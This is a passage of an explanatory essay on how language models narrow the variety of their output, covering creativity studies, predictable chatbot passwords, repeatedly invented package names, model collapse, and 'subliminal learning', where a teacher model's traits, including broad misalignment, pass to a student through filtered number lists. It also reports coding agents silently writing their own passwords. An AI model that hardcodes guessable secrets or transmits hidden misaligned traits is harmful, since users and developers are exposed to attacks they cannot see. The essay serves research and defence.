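Doshi and Hauser ran the best-known experiment on this in 2024, in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers who could request up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable they seemed) than stories by people who worked alone. Writers who had done poorly on a creativity test gained the most. But the stories written with access to the model's ideas were more similar to one another.

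The two results are compatible. The model helps each writer produce a better story than they would have written alone. The loss appears only when someone compares all the stories with each other, so no writer has a reason to refuse the help.

Part of the effect may not be specific to language models, because the control group received no ideas at all, and people who all took suggestions from the same novelist would probably also converge. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski used a fairer comparison in a 2024 study with 36 participants, who brainstormed both with ChatGPT and with *Oblique Strategies*, a deck of cards carrying cryptic advice for artists. People produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, with ChatGPT than with the cards, but different people's ideas were more alike. They also felt less responsible for the ideas they produced with ChatGPT.

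In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (ICLR 2024), Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a post-trained version. Only InstructGPT made different people's essays significantly more alike. The extra similarity came mainly from the text the model contributed, and the sentences people wrote themselves were no less varied. This fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers, and it suggests that the writers hadn't started to think like the model.

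All three experiments used models that are now several generations old. Later studies disagree about the size of the effect, and one found the opposite. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed more than 800 people examples of creative ideas before asking for one of their own. Some examples came from ChatGPT and some from earlier participants. Heavy exposure to ChatGPT's ideas did not change how creative individual ideas were, but it made the ideas as a group more varied.

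The studies' designs probably explain the difference. Ashkinaze's participants saw the model's ideas alongside other people's, so the model added to the pool of ideas. In the study by Doshi and Hauser, the model was the only source of suggestions. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed earlier brainstorming experiments in which some participants used ChatGPT, and found that its users' ideas were generally less diverse. When the task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, nine people who had used ChatGPT independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

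Convergence can also mean that one group starts to write more like another. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people from India and the United States write about culturally specific subjects, with or without a model's suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more American in style, and they increased the Americans' writing speed more than the Indians'. An average similarity score would show that the two groups' writing had become more alike, but not which group's writing had changed.

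#### From an hour to several years

Most of these experiments lasted one sitting, but people worry about effects over years, which very few studies address. In *When ChatGPT Is Gone* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues followed 61 students through a week of creative tasks and tested them again after 30 days. Students with ChatGPT did better while they had it and fell back to their starting level without it, but their answers had become more alike and stayed that way after they lost access. In two experiments with 1,100 people, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that help from a model could raise performance during a task and hurt it afterwards, when people worked alone.

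In these studies the individual gain fades, while in one of them the loss for the group persists. That would be unfortunate if it held generally, but 61 students is a small sample, and 30 days is too short to show whether the pattern lasts for years.

Studies of published text cover longer periods but have trouble establishing a cause. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, describes work by Sourati and colleagues on 880,000 text records. They found that language models kept the core content of texts but made the writing more uniform and less complex. Losing variety in style is still a loss, though a smaller one than losing variety in ideas. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that styles converge even when people write with models from different companies, and suggests that assistants may gradually narrow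 the range of styles people use. It also describes research in which students who enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to a model's text, while those who struggled were more likely to adopt it unchanged. The average effect may therefore depend on who is using the model.

"Artificial Hivemind" called the sameness of models a long-term safety risk to human creativity. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, the study measured models and collected no human baseline. It therefore can't show what happens to people. A test of the long-term claim would randomly assign some people an assistant for many months and others a search engine or human-written suggestions, and regularly ask both groups for work done without help. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to conclude that shared suggestions often make a group's work more alike during the task, and that lasting changes in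 how people think are possible but unproven.

### Passwords that only look random

Measurements are much less ambiguous for security, because the right baseline is known exactly. A good password generator makes every possible password equally likely, so any repetition in a small test is a failure.

*Vibe Password Generation*, a report by the AI security company Irregular, describes sending "Please generate a password" to Claude Opus 4.6 in 50 separate conversations at a temperature of 0.7. The model gave 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. The passwords looked strong, and popular checkers estimated the strength of one typical example at around 100 bits. One checker judged that cracking it would take centuries.

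Bits are the same entropy that appears in the effective number of answers, with logarithms to base 2, so *b* bits correspond to 2ᵇ equally likely passwords. Sixteen characters drawn evenly from a set of 70 give

$$16 \times \log_2 70 \approx 98 \text{ bits}$$

Irregular estimated that Claude's passwords had about 27 bits of entropy, based on how often each character appeared at each position. That is effectively about 134 million possible passwords instead of about 3 × 10²⁹, few enough for a computer to try quickly. For a 20-character password from GPT-5.2, the company used the model's token probabilities and estimated about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a random password of that length.

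The figure of 27 bits is a rough estimate. Adding up the positions treats them as independent, which they clearly aren't, and this makes the estimate too high. Estimating each position from only 50 passwords tends to lower it. The figure is also an average, so it understates the risk to someone who gets the most common password. The collision probability measures repetition more directly. The 50 passwords form 1,225 pairs, of which 156 match, so two people who sent the same request under those settings would get the same password about 13% of the time. If the passwords really had 98 bits of entropy, a match would be extremely unlikely.

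NDTV's *Using An AI-Generated Password?* reports that Sky News checked the findings and also got a similarly structured password from Claude. In a test the article describes, Claude gave 23 different passwords in 50 attempts, and a different password was the most common, appearing ten times. The two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the model. If so, an update may change the most common password without making the choice less predictable. The article says OpenAI's and Google's models repeated whole passwords less but still followed recognisable patterns.

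Raising the temperature doesn't fix this. At 1.0, the highest setting available for Claude, two of ten passwords were still the one it had produced most often before, and at 0 all ten were. Prompting a model to make up a string and do arithmetic on it can make simple choices much more even, but nobody has shown that this meets the standard for secret keys. There is no reason to depend on it when every modern operating system has a secure source of randomness.

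The problem is less visible when coding agents write passwords themselves. These agents can run a secure generator with a single command, and often do, but Irregular found that small changes in wording could alter this. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 typically used a secure generator when asked to "generate" a password, but wrote the password itself when asked to "suggest" one. Some agents also wrote their own passwords when setting up a database, even though nobody had mentioned a password, so the developer may never learn that the agent chose one.

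People should let a password manager generate their passwords, or use passkeys, and should replace any password that a chatbot wrote. Developers should have agents get passwords from the system's secure generator, use technical controls where they can to stop agents from making up their own, and search generated code for hardcoded passwords. An instruction in the agent's configuration file also helps, but Irregular treats it as secondary to technical controls.

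### Package names that don't exist

Repetition makes passwords less secure because they are supposed to be unpredictable. It also creates a security problem when a model repeatedly gives the same incorrect name for a software library.

Programmers build on *packages*, which are pieces of code that others have published in public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Models that write code sometimes refer to packages that don't exist. If the invented name were different each time, installation would just fail, but when the same name keeps coming up, someone can publish harmful code under it, and a user who trusts the model may install that code.

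*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often 16 models from 2023 and 2024 recommended software packages that don't exist. Across 576,000 code samples, 19.7% of the 2.23 million recommended packages were invented. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts, never for 39%, and in only some of the runs for the remaining 18%.

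Those percentages apply to prompts that had already produced an invented package name once, so they overstate how often a random prompt yields one that recurs. They still reveal a problem for methods that detect errors through disagreement between samples. For 43% of these names, all ten further samples would include the same nonexistent package, and a majority vote would pick it.

Changing the decoding settings doesn't help much either. Higher temperatures produced more invented names, and the rate rose steeply above a temperature of 1. Changing top-p, top-k or min-p raised the rate slightly. Lower temperatures produced fewer invented names, but when a false name is the model's most likely output, a low temperature only makes the model produce it more consistently.

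#### The same names from different companies

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the main experiment on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with one answer to each of about 40,000 prompts. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions referred to invented packages, about the same rate as for the commercial models of 2024. The open model was no longer worse than the others.

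All five models invented the same 104 names. These make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but 2,699 (42%) of the 6,363 invented mentions. Spracklen and colleagues had found that 81% of invented names were each invented by only one of their 16 models, but that figure counts each name once, however often it appears. The most common invented names tend to be shared between models, so changing provider protects a user less than the 81% suggests.

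There is no human baseline for this either. Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one character away from a real package, and people make that kind of mistake too. Tutorials that use a package's informal name could also lead people and models to the same wrong name. This affects the explanation for the shared names more than the risk, since the name is equally wrong whether a person or a model produces it.

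Churilov also checked whether anyone had registered the invented names. About six months later, 25 of the 2,282 existed, and at least one had carried malicious code. Registration alone proves little, because researchers and defenders also reserve names. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had removed. Churilov's list of shared names had been public by accident for most of those six months. The published names weren't registered more often than comparable unpublished ones, but the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

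Looking a name up in the registry isn't a sufficient check, since an attacker may have published it already. A developer should confirm an unfamiliar package through the project's own documentation, or allow automatic installation only from a list that someone has reviewed. Spracklen and colleagues call such lists blunt and demanding to maintain, which is true, but they work whether or not the model improves. They also tested changes to two models:

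| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, invented packages | CodeLlama 7B, invented packages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Giving the model descriptions of real packages | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Asking the model to check its own suggestions | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning on valid answers | 2.7% | 10.3% |

Fine-tuning lowered the DeepSeek model's success rate on a test of writing short programs from 51.4% to 25.3%, though it otherwise looks best by far.

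### What happens when models learn from models

Text that models write ends up on the web and in training data, so a narrow output distribution can affect later models. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., *Nature*, 2024) describes this risk. If each model learns only from its predecessor's output, rare cases disappear first, and later models then settle on a distribution with little variety and little resemblance to the original. The paper calls this *model collapse*. It differs from mode collapse because it happens over several generations of models and needs no preference training.

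A model that learns only by counting shows why the tail goes first. Suppose it sees 100 examples, copies their proportions exactly, and writes 100 examples for the next model. An answer with a true probability of 1% is missing from the first 100 examples 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Once it is missing, no later model can produce it. The chance *D* that two samples differ also shrinks, on average, by the same factor in every generation:

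$$\mathbb{E}[D_t] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{t} D_0$$

Here *n* is the number of examples and *t* is the number of generations. For suits with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, *D* starts at 70%. The last column shows what happens if a tenth of each later training set, on average, comes from the real distribution instead.

| Generation | Only the previous model's output | With 10% real data |
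|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 10 | 63% | 67% |
| 100 | 26% | 66% |
| no limit | 0% | 66% |

A modest supply of real examples doesn't merely slow the decline in this example. It stops it, because a lost suit can come back.

Unlike a model that learns by counting, real language models generalise to cases they haven't seen, and they also make errors of their own. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a very small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then trained each further copy on the output of the one before. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation kept 10% of the original data, the decline was minor.

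Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues built the main reply on that point in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They argued that nobody throws away the old internet when new text appears, so the realistic case is one in which data accumulate. For linear regression, a simple statistical model that they could solve exactly, replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds

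$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times its starting value. The newest batch is half of the pile in the second generation and a third in the next, so each generation's mistakes count for less. Small language models and image models behaved in a similar way in their experiments.

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues answered that even one synthetic example in a thousand can do damage. In their setting, when synthetic data makes up a fixed share of the training set, enlarging the set stops improving the model beyond some point. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because an error can stop shrinking while staying within bounds. In a 2025 position paper, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse and argued that the most alarming forecasts rest on conditions that developers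 don't create. Three of them also took part in the reanalysis of the Hivemind study.

They seem right that a developer who keeps older human text and filters new text has little reason to expect gibberish. The gradual disappearance of rare cases is harder to dismiss, partly because the usual measure would hardly register it. If an answer's true probability is 0.1% and a model gives it 0.01%, the answer has become ten times rarer, but the average loss rises by only about 0.001. A test that reports average error over all text can therefore miss the change. To detect it, someone would have to test rare dialects, unusual diagnoses or minority opinions separately.

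Later models can also lose variety without sampling error, because developers often train on model output deliberately and the teacher's distribution is usually already sharpened. If every generation squared the suits' probabilities and rescaled them, as a temperature of 0.5 does, three generations would take hearts from 40% to 91% and clubs from 10% to about one in 70,000. More examples wouldn't prevent this, because each generation would be copying the sharpened distribution accurately. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through a single step of this kind, losing most of its variety while imitating two teacher models. It also became far more accurate, which is why developers accept the loss of variety.

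### Traits that pass through meaningless choices

The harm from learning another model's habits can extend beyond what one can see in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any reply that contained something other than numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining replies and asked it for its favourite animal. It named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

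Copies trained on numbers from a teacher without that instruction showed no comparable increase. The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become generally malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code, and they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to open questions about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

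Many different number lists would have satisfied the request equally well, but the lists the teacher model produced still carried information about that model.

The mathematics explains why the student has to share the teacher's origin. Suppose both start with the same parameters θ₀, and the teacher then changes by a small amount δ. For a given input, its outputs change by about *J*δ, where the matrix *J* records how each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step of size η to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, its own parameters change by

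$$\Delta = \eta J^{\top} J \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. Training on numbers moves the student a little towards the teacher in every respect, including its preference for owls. A student with a different starting point has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds. The experiments fit this account, since the trait generally didn't pass between GPT-4.1 nano and a Qwen model, or when the researchers put the numbers in a prompt instead of training on them.

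The proof covers one small training step, whereas fine-tuning takes thousands, so the evidence for real models comes mostly from the experiments. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced most of the transfer to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Masking those tokens mostly removed the effect, and small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

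The risk is therefore greatest when a company uses one version of a model (the teacher) to write training data for another version built on the same base, which is a common practice. Checking the data for harmful content isn't enough, so the company should also test the teacher. It can reduce the risk by using a teacher built on a different base. The experiments give little reason to fear the same effect from ordinary web text, which mixes the work of many models and people, though nobody has measured this directly.

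### When every copy makes the same choice

A model that always recommends the same restaurant may influence where people eat across a whole city, while a person who does so affects a few friends. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic lists this among the ways Claude's position differs from that of a human professional. It argues that because every copy of a model generation has the same weights, the copies' choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. It asks Claude to think of a reply as a policy, by imagining a thousand different people sending the same message, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity.

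Copies of a model with identical weights have identical output distributions, but they don't always make the same choices. Two copies that name suits with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10% agree only 30% of the time. Copies agree more often when the distribution is narrow and their conversations are similar. The 13% match rate is far too high for passwords but might be tolerable for jokes. If the model has a false belief, however, all the copies share it, even when their wording varies.

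The claim that mistakes compound is also only partly right. Suppose a million people ask the same question, and any adviser has a 1% chance of getting it wrong.

| Advisers | Average number of wrong answers | What usually happens | Chance that more than 50,000 people are misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million independent people | 10,000 | between 9,700 and 10,300 wrong | practically 0% |
| Copies that always agree | 10,000 | none wrong | 1% |

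Correlation doesn't change the average number of errors, but it replaces a steady number of them with a small chance that everybody is wrong at once. Whether that is worse depends on how the harm adds up. If each wrong answer wastes ten minutes of one person's time, the two rows are equally bad. If a hospital system can cope with scattered mistakes but not with a whole country taking the same wrong dose, the second row is much worse. The table omits one advantage of the copies. Somebody will notice an error that reaches a million people, and the developer can then correct it everywhere, which nobody could do for a million independent advisers.

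Two other versions of the argument are stronger. One concerns slight preferences. If 51% of people would choose one option and 49% the other, a model that always picks the majority's option turns a near-tie into a unanimous choice. None of its answers is mistaken, but people lose all the variety in their choices and whatever they might have learned from the less popular option.

The other problem concerns choices that are harmless one at a time. Suppose four roads are equally quick and each can carry 300 cars, and a thousand drivers ask the same assistant which to take. If it names the first road every time, each driver gets a correct answer, but together the answers cause a traffic jam. Choosing at random puts about 250 cars on each road. Randomising works here because the answers are interchangeable. It would not help with the wrong dose, where the model needs to be right and people need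 an independent source to catch its errors.

Imagining a thousand senders, as the constitution suggests, is useful for both kinds of question, but it mainly helps with differences between the people asking. It doesn't ensure that the replies from a thousand copies of Claude vary as much or as little as they should. A developer can check that only by sampling. For a recommendation that many people will follow, the developer can send the request in a few hundred separate conversations that resemble real ones, measure how often two answers match, and consider what would happen if everyone acted on the most common answer.
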